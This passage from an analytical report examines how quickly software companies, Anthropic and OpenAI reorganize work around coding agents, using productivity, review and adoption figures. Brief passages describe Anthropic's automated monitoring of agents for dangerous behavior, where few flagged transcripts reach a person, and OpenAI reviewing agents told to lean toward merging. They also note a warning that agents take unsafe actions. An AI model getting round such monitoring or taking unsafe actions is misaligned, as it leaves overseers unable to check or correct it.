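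The developers do not seem to have gamed the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk it. Features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. These checks do not measure how much the additional code was worth to customers.

He and colleagues conclude that the company they studied adapted gradually. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, and rose further as their total use grew. But the average gain was 32 percent three months after starting, 27 percent at six months and 41 percent at nine, which doesn't look much like a steady learning curve. The heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as much from their first month, while light users gained nothing. Heavy use may be a result of high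 output as well as a cause of it.

Better models could also explain the ten months. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their gains fell and then leveled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose model didn't change, showed no such rise.

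At the mandate company, by contrast, AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any new model. That test was weak, because only 36 developers still worked without AI after Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026. It also could not detect an improvement that reached everyone at once, and the large shared increase came in those same months. The GitHub evidence is more convincing. If it applies to this company, the company spent some of the ten months waiting for a better tool and adjusted faster than it appears to have.

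Old code limited the gains from AI, much as old buildings limited the gains from electricity in factories. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. The estimated increase in older repositories was only 12 percent, too small to distinguish from no effect. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

### Twice as many reviews per person

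The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also reviewed less closely. The share of pull requests on which they left written comments fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests in total but could not keep up with the increase.

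Human review still caused delays. Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically.

Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes were not unusually common in the two weeks after AI-written changes. These measures would detect a sudden collapse in quality but not code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

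This was a real reorganization, and much of it took only months, whereas Microsoft took years to replace the tests for its online service. The company with the mandate trained no models, yet it worked around its main bottleneck, which weakens the premise that labs adjust faster because they build their own tools. A lab might still build a better reviewer, or build one sooner.

Other companies, including many of those Chen and Stratton studied, seem to have the same bottleneck. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (Galstian, 2026) describes data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, but review time rose 91 percent, and Faros found no link between AI use and company-wide performance. Faros sells software for measuring engineering work, and Galstian writes for a company that sells AI coding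 and review tools, so both have a commercial interest in this diagnosis, though it fits the evidence from the mandate company.

### DORA's expected dip

DORA's surveys suggest that AI has begun to speed up delivery without making it more reliable. In 2024, respondents who used more AI worked on teams that delivered software more slowly. By 2025, more AI use went with faster delivery but still with less stable software, as TechTarget reported. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, said it was no surprise that speed improved first.

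More than 80 percent of respondents to the 2025 DORA survey believed that AI had made them more productive. AI use was most strongly associated with individual effectiveness, and next most strongly with instability. It was not associated with less burnout or less friction at work. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) concludes that AI amplifies what is already there, helping strong teams and exposing the problems of weak ones. This is plausible but hard to test, because almost any mixture of good and bad results would fit it.

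DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (April 2026) applies the J-curve to AI coding tools and gives three reasons to expect productivity to dip at first. People take time from their ordinary work to learn the tools. They then have to check more code, some of which looks right but isn't. Testing and approval also have to handle more changes.

The curve in that report is conceptual, not plotted from measurements. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), an episode of the podcast DevOps Paradox, puts the dip at one to three months, but DORA describes its depth and duration as unpredictable. At the mandate company, the number of pull requests did not dip when developers began to use AI. If a dip occurred, it was at a later step, such as release, or in work that pull requests don't record.

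DORA's worked examples show how instability can reduce the benefit. In one, a business with $100 million in revenue releases six more features a year and earns almost $1 million more. In another, a company goes from 50 releases a year to 56 while its failure rate rises from 5 to 6 percent. If each failure lasts four hours and costs $100,000 an hour, annual downtime costs rise from $1 million to about $1.34 million. That increase equals roughly a third of the extra revenue in the first example. A third example counts $11 million in avoided hiring, based on the time developers save. Most of the projected return therefore depends on time saved, which is difficult to measure.

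### Measuring the time saved

Developers' estimates of how much time AI saves them can change abruptly. In Atlassian's survey, the share who said it saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 percent to 26 percent within a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools improved over that year, so they probably did not become that much less useful. Developers may have come to take the savings for granted, or a different mix of developers may have answered.

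Experiments avoid this problem by timing the same kind of work with and without AI. The best-known one is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

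METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4 percent for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR does not trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken.

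An experiment can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, three take one hour each and the other seven take nine hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34 percent. If the developer withholds the three tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured saving will be only 10 percent.

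METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of how large. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant described keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial and warned against citing the result even three months later.

METR then surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI had changed their work. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as a polished dashboard for a small project.

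Even the lower figures are doubtful. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed the largest gains, and it was confident that the two whose finished work it could see had overstated theirs. The typical respondent also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, during the months when the first trial found that AI slowed developers down. The trial involved different people doing different work, but the conflict suggests that people's recollections of their gains are unreliable.

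### Do these results apply to labs?

People at AI labs know the tools better than almost anyone, so they might gain more from them, and some evidence supports this. In METR's survey, people with more experience of AI tools and people at startups reported larger gains. The heaviest users at the mandate company tripled their output. The gains there were also largest in newer code, and labs such as Anthropic have little code that is more than a few years old.

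METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers from Anthropic's figures on merged code that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, though others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that new lines of code are as good and as concise as old ones. On GitHub, lines of code overstated the gain in finished work more than any other measure did.

Other results count against the objection. METR's own staff, who follow AI closely, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic. The mandate company found no significant difference in gains between junior and senior engineers. In three randomized trials of autocomplete at large companies, covering about 5,000 developers, newer employees gained 27 to 39 percent and longer-serving ones 8 to 13 percent, according to Galstian. Programming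 experience differs from experience with AI, but these results make it harder to assume that the most expert staff gain the most.

Knowing a tool well mainly shortens the early part of the adjustment. A skilled user can give an agent better instructions and soon learns which tasks to trust it with, but still has to wait for a colleague to review the result. The objection is therefore stronger for first use and general use than for reorganized work and the output gain. It would be stronger for the last two as well if a lab had removed its review bottleneck without simply checking less.

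### Dates for the four stages

The following dates are for coding agents, because autocomplete required little reorganization. The estimates for ordinary software companies are judgments based on incomplete evidence.

| Stage | Mandate company | Typical ordinary software company | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | By July 2025 | First half of 2025 | A few months either way |
| General use | By April 2026 | Mid-2026 | Late 2025 to early 2027 |
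| Reorganized work | Under way, mainly in code review | 2028 | 2027 to 2032 |
| Output gain | Twice the pull requests by April 2026; finished output unknown | 2028 | 2027 to 2032, with partial gains earlier |

The date of first use is the most certain, because the agents came out between February and May 2025. The estimate for general use depends mostly on the company with the mandate, where AI wrote about 90 percent of pull requests by April 2026. That company was unusually keen to use AI, so others probably took longer. Some surveys find that 90 percent of developers use AI, but they rarely separate agents from simpler tools, so they don't show when agents came into general use.

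The range for reorganized work comes from the earlier cases. Facebook needed a year to change its release process, and Microsoft's developer division needed almost six. At those speeds, a company that reached general use in mid-2026 would finish reorganizing between 2027 and 2032. The earlier end of that range is more likely, because agents can rewrite old tests and the mandate company changed its reviewing quickly. Companies with a lot of old code will probably finish later.

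The timing of the output gain is the hardest to establish because nobody has measured the gain well inside ordinary companies. The 30 percent rise in releases on GitHub suggests that some of the gain has already happened, as it did at Netflix and Microsoft before they finished reorganizing.

If ordinary software companies began adjusting in early 2025 and are 95 percent adjusted by 2028, τ in the illustrative model is about one year. The full range of 2027 to 2032 gives a τ of roughly 8 to 28 months. To beat even the fast end of this range, a lab would have to finish reorganizing around agents within about two years of getting them.

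## Coding agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers were routinely using its coding agent, Claude Code, within about six months of its release in February 2025. An ordinary software company probably needed more than a year. Reorganizing work has taken Anthropic longer. In October 2026, 20 months after the release, Anthropic reported that its agents spent most of each session waiting for people. No published figure shows how much more work the company now finishes.

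Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits when the results look impressive. The company also published most of the caveats to its figures.

### The August 2025 survey

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analyzed about 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. On average, respondents used Claude in 59 percent of their work and thought it made them 50 percent more productive. They recalled using it in 28 percent of their work a year earlier, with a 20 percent gain in productivity. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work, though they may have differed on whether that phrase allowed for light checking.

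The transcripts also show people delegating more to Claude. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input averaged 9.8 in February and 21.2 in August, and people sent a third fewer messages per session. The share of Claude Code tasks that involved new features rose from 14 to 37 percent. Those percentages are shares of a sample, so they don't show how much total work grew.

About half of the respondents answered a post on the company's internal chat. The rest answered direct messages, which had a response rate of 31 percent. Keen users were probably more likely to reply. Respondents also gave their names, so they may have been reluctant to criticize their employer's product.

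The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, has other problems. Its answers were in bands, so a person who could delegate nothing had to choose "0-20%". It offered six sizes of productivity gain but only one answer for getting less done. People who had joined within the past year presumably described their previous jobs when they recalled their earlier use of AI. Some of the rise from 28 to 59 percent may therefore come from people moving to Anthropic, which isn't evidence of how fast the company adjusted.

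Part of the gain was extra work. Respondents estimated that nobody would have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, including data dashboards, documentation and small repairs. If Claude was involved in 59 percent of their output, this extra work made up about 16 percent of the total. A 50 percent rise in total output would then mean a rise of only about 26 percent in work that someone would have done anyway. The extra work may be useful, but probably less so than the work people already thought worth doing.

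Records of merged code are firmer evidence. Merged pull requests per engineer per day rose 67 percent when the engineering teams adopted Claude Code. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* gave the same figure in January 2026, so it probably describes the first wave of adoption in 2025 rather than a later gain.

### Claude's share of the code

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this had come true inside Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams but not all. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disagreed in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, partly on the basis of private conversations with employees. It estimated that Claude wrote about 50 percent of merged lines across the company, and 90 percent on a minority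 of teams. It guessed that even a 90 percent share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's code, and the code not attributed to Claude includes files that other software generated automatically.

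Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic were flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

The two figures together suggest that Claude's share was higher than 80 percent. If people had written 20 percent of the lines, each engineer would have been writing 1.6 times as much code by hand as in 2024. That is hard to believe, given that one employee had written no code for about five months.

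In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams about Mythos Preview, a model they got before customers did. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR's trial had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

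*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's own records. Engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. Agents' working hours passed employees' in March 2026 and were six times as high by August, and 19 times as high in the research teams. But agent hours measure how much people use the tool, and they include time agents spend on bad ideas.

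### How Anthropic reorganized its work

An Anthropic engineer used to write code for a colleague to review. Now the engineer usually sets the goal, and Claude writes and tests the code. Claude also automatically checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged into the main codebase. People still review code, but Anthropic doesn't say what share of changes they read or how closely.

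Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. This is useful because expert engineers had missed those bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users. Anthropic's published result doesn't include false alarms, which waste people's time. When Claude both writes and reviews a change, it may also repeat in the review a mistake it made in the code.

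*When AI builds itself* describes human review as a future bottleneck in one passage but says elsewhere that it already is one. Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, said the same month that coding was no longer the bottleneck (Richmond, 2026, *Anthropic Technical Expert*).

By October the problem had spread from reviewing code to supervising agents in general. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Even infinitely fast agents would therefore shorten these sessions by at most 20 percent. People can run more agents at once, but then each agent waits longer for attention. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether idle agents matter to the business.

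Employees could not read everything their agents produced. At 250 words a minute, an employee in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read one week's output, and a week has only 168 hours. Agents are also poor at showing what is urgent, and one engineer compared them to children who report an unopened juice box with as much alarm as a bleeding finger.

Employees responded with "meta-work", the study's term for tasks such as writing instructions for agents, building dashboards to monitor them and having one agent check another. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of employees' Claude sessions, and its share was highest, at 29 percent, in the infrastructure teams.

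Anthropic also automated much of its monitoring for dangerous behavior. One system can block an agent's action before it happens, and another reviews finished work. The second flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only about 50 of those reach a person, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The best dates for these changes come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of the work from general instructions while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. To build the index behind these figures, Anthropic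 sorted about 15,000 tasks into 542 categories. Claude models researched how the tasks were done and rated them, so the index depends on Claude's judgment of its own role.

Anthropic's technical departments began discussing a reduced need for junior staff in January 2026, and in April the engineering and research teams made junior hiring a lower priority. That spring, a team that had written short texts for the company's website handed that work to AI and began writing prompts and tests for Claude.

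### Waiting for better tools

Anthropic's staff had chatbots from 2023, but merged code per engineer did not begin to rise until 2025, once Claude could run code itself. The years before that shouldn't count as adjustment lag for coding agents, because staff had no agents to reorganize their work around. They were still copying snippets between a chat window and an editor.

Growth sped up in 2026, a year after the tool arrived, which also suggests that the tool improved. In the illustrative model, the gain from a tool that doesn't change rises fastest at the start and then levels off. The company may instead have found a much better way to use the tool.

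Claude has improved on a test Anthropic gives each new model, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks in staff's own work also rose, from 26 to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026, as judged by another Claude.

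Better models also helped users outside Anthropic. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains among early Claude Code users jumped after Opus 4.5, even though those users had not reorganized a company. Much of Anthropic's growth in 2026 would therefore probably have happened even if it had not changed how it worked.

Early access explains less of the gain in 2025 than in 2026. Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code before Claude Code's public release, so any earlier internal use of the agent had not yet given the company much of an advantage. The fourfold estimate from March 2026 concerns a model that staff had before customers did. It is poor evidence that Anthropic adjusts faster than other companies, because it compares staff with an unusually good tool to the same staff without any AI.

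### More code or more output?

The 2025 figures allow a fairer comparison, because Anthropic and outside developers used much the same agents then. The table compares Anthropic with the developers on GitHub that Demirer and colleagues studied, 21 to 30 weeks after those developers adopted agents that work under supervision.

| Measure | Anthropic, per engineer | GitHub, per developer |
|---|---|---|
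| Pull requests | 1.67 times, in 2025 | 1.65 times |
| Lines of code | 8 times, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | 8.4 times |
| Commits | 5.1 times, since December 2025 | 2.1 times |
| Releases | Not given | 1.2 times |

As the first two rows show, ordinary developers had nearly the same increase in lines of code as Anthropic's eightfold one, but they made only 20 percent more releases. Anthropic's increase alone therefore doesn't show that AI has transformed the company.

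The comparison probably understates Anthropic's gain, because its engineers program full time and the most active developers on GitHub gained much less than average. Anthropic's line count also includes only merged code. But Demirer and colleagues adjusted for growth that would have happened anyway, while Anthropic's totals include it. Anthropic is clearly ahead only on commits, and agents can raise that number by making smaller commits.

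Wilmers and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of agents by comparing 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who did not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions, and controlled for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Adopters added much more code afterwards. According to Park, Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that people did not adopt agents at random times, so new projects may explain part of the increase.

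The extra code does not seem to be worse. The study compared each person's agent-written code with code they wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often people later deleted or reversed it. This is good evidence that agents are not adding large amounts of broken code, but it doesn't show that the code was needed, because unnecessary features can also stay in a codebase for years.

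Other departments count things closer to finished output. Each salesperson closed more deals, and the legal team processed more contracts. Anthropic's revenue per employee is also two to four times what Google's and Meta's were at the same age. But demand for Claude was rising quickly, so salespeople would have closed more deals anyway, and revenue per employee depends on prices and spending on computing power as well as how people work.

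Anthropic's main product is better models, and none of these figures measures how much faster it develops them. METR tried to answer that question using non-public data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

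In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the models Anthropic had on July 15 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This suggests that AI contributed substantially to research, but it doesn't show how much faster the research went. Heavy AI use doesn't guarantee a speed-up, since Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its overall progress.

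Anthropic has shown that its staff widely use coding agents and merge much more code than before. Its engineering output has probably risen too, but the public evidence is consistent with anything from less than double to nearly four times the earlier level.

### Could the figures hide a dip?

Anthropic's charts show no fall in output when agents arrived. But the charts are quarterly, so they could fail to show a dip as short as the fast organization's in the illustrative model.

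In the August 2025 survey, answers about time spent clustered at opposite ends. Despite the average gain of 50 percent, some respondents spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. They mentioned debugging and cleaning up its code, and understanding code they had not written. Some of the extra time was worthwhile because it went into more thorough testing or problems they would otherwise have given up on.

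Counting code can also hide the work that goes into reorganizing. In the usual J-curve, measured productivity dips at first because intangible investment isn't counted as output, but at Anthropic much of that investment is code. An engineer who spends a month building a dashboard to monitor agents merges thousands of lines, which the company counts the same way as product code. Measured output can therefore rise even when engineers do less work on products.

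Meta-work suggests how large this effect could be. It accounts for 22 percent of Claude sessions, which may differ from its share of employees' time. If the two were similar, meta-work would take close to the fifth of labor assumed in the illustrative model. A tool that made people 50 percent more productive would then raise their ordinary output by only about 17 percent while the reorganizing continued. Meeting time also rose, by 16 percent in a year among technical staff who don't manage anyone, partly because the company was growing quickly.

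A long and severe dip in productivity is unlikely, since most surveyed staff thought they were getting more done. A short dip, or a longer one limited to certain teams, would fit all the published figures.

### Dates for the four stages

The dates for ordinary companies are the estimates from the previous section.

| Stage | Anthropic | Typical ordinary software company |
|---|---|---|
| First use | By February 2025 | First half of 2025 |
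| General use | About August 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| Reorganized work | Under way; automated review of every change by June 2026 | 2028 |
| Output gain | More merged code in 2025; finished output unknown | 2028 |

The survey probably attracted keen users, so general use could have come a few months later than August 2025. It is unlikely to have come after January 2026, because by then teams were writing 70 to 90 percent of their code with Claude Code's help.

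Anthropic had not finished reorganizing its work by October 2026. If finishing means completing 95 percent of the adjustment, counting from February 2025 puts τ at about seven months or more. The lowest τ in the range for ordinary companies was eight months, so Anthropic would have to finish by early 2027 to beat it. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 lowers the minimum τ to less than four months, but ordinary companies got that model too, so their adjustment would also have to be counted from its release.

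Of the comparisons, the mandate company gives the least support to the idea that labs adjust faster. In April 2026, AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's pull requests, and the company had automated most of its code review. A month later, Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80 percent of its merged lines of code. Pull requests and lines aren't the same measure, and Anthropic had reached general use earlier. But in using AI to write and review code, an ordinary software company determined to change seems to have been less than a year behind.

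## Reorganizing engineering around agents at OpenAI

OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, in April 2025, but its engineers didn't do most of their AI work with it until that December. One small team changed much faster. It banned hand-written code, worked at about a tenth of its normal speed for six weeks, and later merged more changes per engineer than the mandate company. But the team was building a new product from an empty codebase, and OpenAI has had to change its existing systems more gradually.

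### From ChatGPT to Codex

For months after Codex's release, OpenAI's staff mostly kept using ChatGPT. Through August 2025, the average employee generated less than 10 percent of their output tokens with Codex, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Output tokens are the small pieces of text that a model writes, and this measure covers only ChatGPT and Codex.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that the average engineer's share passed 90 percent by March 2026. Legal and recruiting staff had barely started in January, but they reached about 20 percent by early April and 75 percent within another month. Technical skill seems to have affected when people started more than how fast they changed. The departments that started later also had a better product and colleagues to learn from.

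OpenAI's employees knew the models well, could use them without limit and worked alongside the people who built them, yet many kept using a chatbot for most of a year. Some were probably right to wait, since OpenAI says that use of Codex grew as its abilities did. The shift to Codex also coincided with a company-wide effort to encourage its adoption, including training sessions and regular feedback, so building a tool evidently does not make everyone at a company reorganize around it unprompted.

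By June 2026, OpenAI's staff used Codex very differently from its customers. The skills in the last row are saved sets of instructions for recurring tasks.

| June 2026 | OpenAI staff | Business customers | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of all output tokens | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who ran only one agent at a time that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

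Johnston and colleagues think business customers in mid-2026 looked much as OpenAI had in the second half of 2025, which would put OpenAI roughly six months to a year ahead. The first row probably exaggerates the lead, because an engineer who asks ChatGPT questions but writes code with Anthropic's agent counts as someone who hasn't moved to agents. Constantin (2026) also points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every figure comes from OpenAI.

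### A product without hand-written code

*Harness engineering*, by the engineer Lopopolo (2026), is the best account of reorganized work at OpenAI. A harness is everything around a model that helps it work, such as instructions, tests and tools. His team set out to build a product in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. The first code went into an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later it held about a million lines, the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product.

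The team began with three engineers and grew to seven. It averaged 3.5 merged pull requests per engineer per day. Lopopolo estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken about ten times as long, but nobody built the same product that way for comparison.

Developers at the mandate company were merging about two pull requests per working day by April 2026, so Lopopolo's team was about 1.7 times as fast. That is a modest lead for a team with no old code and no required human review. But its pull requests were probably much larger. They added about 670 lines on average, while the typical one at the mandate company had 61.

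Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports a larger rise, from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week to 70. The first number is almost certainly a daily rate, because at 3.5 a week, even seven engineers would have merged only about 540 in five months. If the rate is daily, the increase was fourfold instead of twentyfold.

### What the agents needed

Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked information and tools that a human engineer would have had. Whenever Codex failed at a task, the team worked out what was missing and had Codex build it.

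The engineers first put all their instructions in one long file, but it left the agents less room for the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that pointed to more detailed documents. They also had to write down decisions they had made in chat or only remembered, because agents could see only what was in the repository. One agent now looks for outdated documents and proposes corrections.

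Automated checks enforce strict rules about which parts of the program may depend on others. When a change breaks a rule, the agent gets an error message with instructions for fixing it. Lopopolo says companies usually put off this kind of structure until they have hundreds of engineers, but his team needed it almost from the start.

The team also let each agent start its own copy of the app, click through it, take screenshots, and read its logs and performance measurements. An engineer could then ask an agent to make the app start in under 0.8 seconds, and the agent could check whether it had succeeded.

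As the agents produced more code, people could not test all of it, so the team handed nearly all review to other agents. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo recalls that the coding agent acted on every comment from the reviewing agent, so some changes kept being revised. The team then told the reviewing agents to lean toward merging and let the coding agent dispute their comments.

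This removed the review bottleneck more completely than the mandate company did, partly because the team checked less. When a test fails unpredictably, the team often reruns it later instead of delaying the change. Lopopolo concedes that this would be irresponsible for a team that produced less code, but argues that corrections are easy when agents make them. Corrections were also easier because the product was an internal test version. A person still had to approve a trial of the app before each release.

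The team sometimes had to reorganize again when a new model arrived. One version of Codex could run commands in the background and was less likely to wait for slow ones, so the engineers rebuilt the system that assembles the program. They tried several designs within a week until builds took less than a minute. Lopopolo doubts he could have done this in a codebase where other people had opinions about such changes.

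His team also influenced Codex by consulting closely with its developers on features the team needed, such as skills and scheduled tasks. The team then no longer had to maintain its own versions. This is direct evidence that labs gain from building their own tools. But OpenAI put the features into a product it sells, so part of the gain was again early access.

### How long the dip lasted

Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. Even after that, the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". That is 20 percent of the week, the same share of labor that goes to reorganizing in the illustrative model. The team eventually wrote down its standards as rules and had agents look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

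These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the J-curve lasted. After a month and a half at a tenth of its normal speed, the team would have been 1.35 months behind where it would have been writing code by hand. If it then worked at twice its normal speed, it would have caught up just under three months after starting. If the whole project really took a tenth of the usual time, the team must have averaged about 14 times its normal speed after the first month and a half, and would have caught up within days. By this estimate, the team made up the lost ground between six weeks and three months after starting.

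The starting date is less certain. Tessl dates the ban on hand-written code to June 2025, more than two months before the first code in the new repository. *Harness engineering* describes slow progress after the first code as well. If both accounts describe one slow period, it could have lasted about four months.

The dip was so deep because the team chose not to write code by hand when the agent failed. Most teams would write it by hand, so their dip should be shallower, but it might last longer because they would have less reason to fix whatever had stopped the agent. Three engineers are too few to affect OpenAI's overall figures, so similar dips on other teams could easily go unnoticed.

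Reorganizing was not the only cause of the recovery. At the end of December, the team merged about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. In early January, after a holiday during which nobody worked on the repository, it merged five to ten using a new model, GPT-5.2.

### New products and existing systems

Lopopolo warns that his team's results depend on how it built this repository and may not apply to other repositories. As of April 2026, he still spent much of his time guiding agents through the hardest work of restructuring existing code.

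OpenAI's other well-known successes with Codex are also new products. Fortune (2026) reported that four engineers built and released the Android version of Sora, OpenAI's video app, in 28 days. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) describes a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang on ChatGPT's advertising product, which his team built in six weeks without hand-written code. Yang still advised other companies to adopt agents gradually, and warned that agents can write poor code and take unsafe actions.

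There is less evidence about older systems. OpenAI keeps much of its code in one large shared repository, and agents greatly increased the number of changes its servers had to handle. OpenAI (2026) describes Pando, which it built to replace the software that stored this code. According to *OpenAI Pando* (2026), a Korean summary, one engineer designed Pando, agents wrote it, and it went from design to live use in ten weeks. It has been running since April 2026. InfoQ's *OpenAI Scales Git for Coding Agents with Pando* (2026) reports that the typical time to upload a change fell by nearly 80 percent.

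Pando updates each branch independently, much like the redesign that GitHub had not yet finished in October 2026. GitHub's task is far harder because it must serve customers worldwide without interrupting their work. Pando is also a new program that engineers can use through the same commands as before. It shows that a lab can quickly replace one part of an old system if that part has clear boundaries, but not that agents can untangle old code without such boundaries.

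OpenAI has also changed some daily routines around its existing software. In October 2026, it reported that engineers investigating failures now use a high-speed mode of Codex by default. In *Codex主管Tibo*, 龙 quotes Tibo Sottiaux, the head of Codex, as saying that every pull request must pass an automated AI security check. The check can block a change on its own. Sottiaux still wants people to discuss what a change is for, preferably before anyone writes the code.

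### Researchers' use of agents

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, they had worked fewer hours in total than people did. (Anthropic's ratio for its research teams was 19 in August, though the companies may count differently.)

The typical OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes the gap as a sign that only a few people are comfortable directing many agents. Over 250 working days, a customer would pay more than $150,000 for the typical researcher's use and more than $1.75 million for a heavy user's. Few ordinary companies would pay that before they knew what they would get for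 it. Cheap access to its own models may therefore help a lab experiment sooner, separately from any advantage it has in size, skill or ability to change the tool.

None of these figures measures research output. The typical researcher generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that mostly shows how much work they gave to AI. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI cautions that it also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

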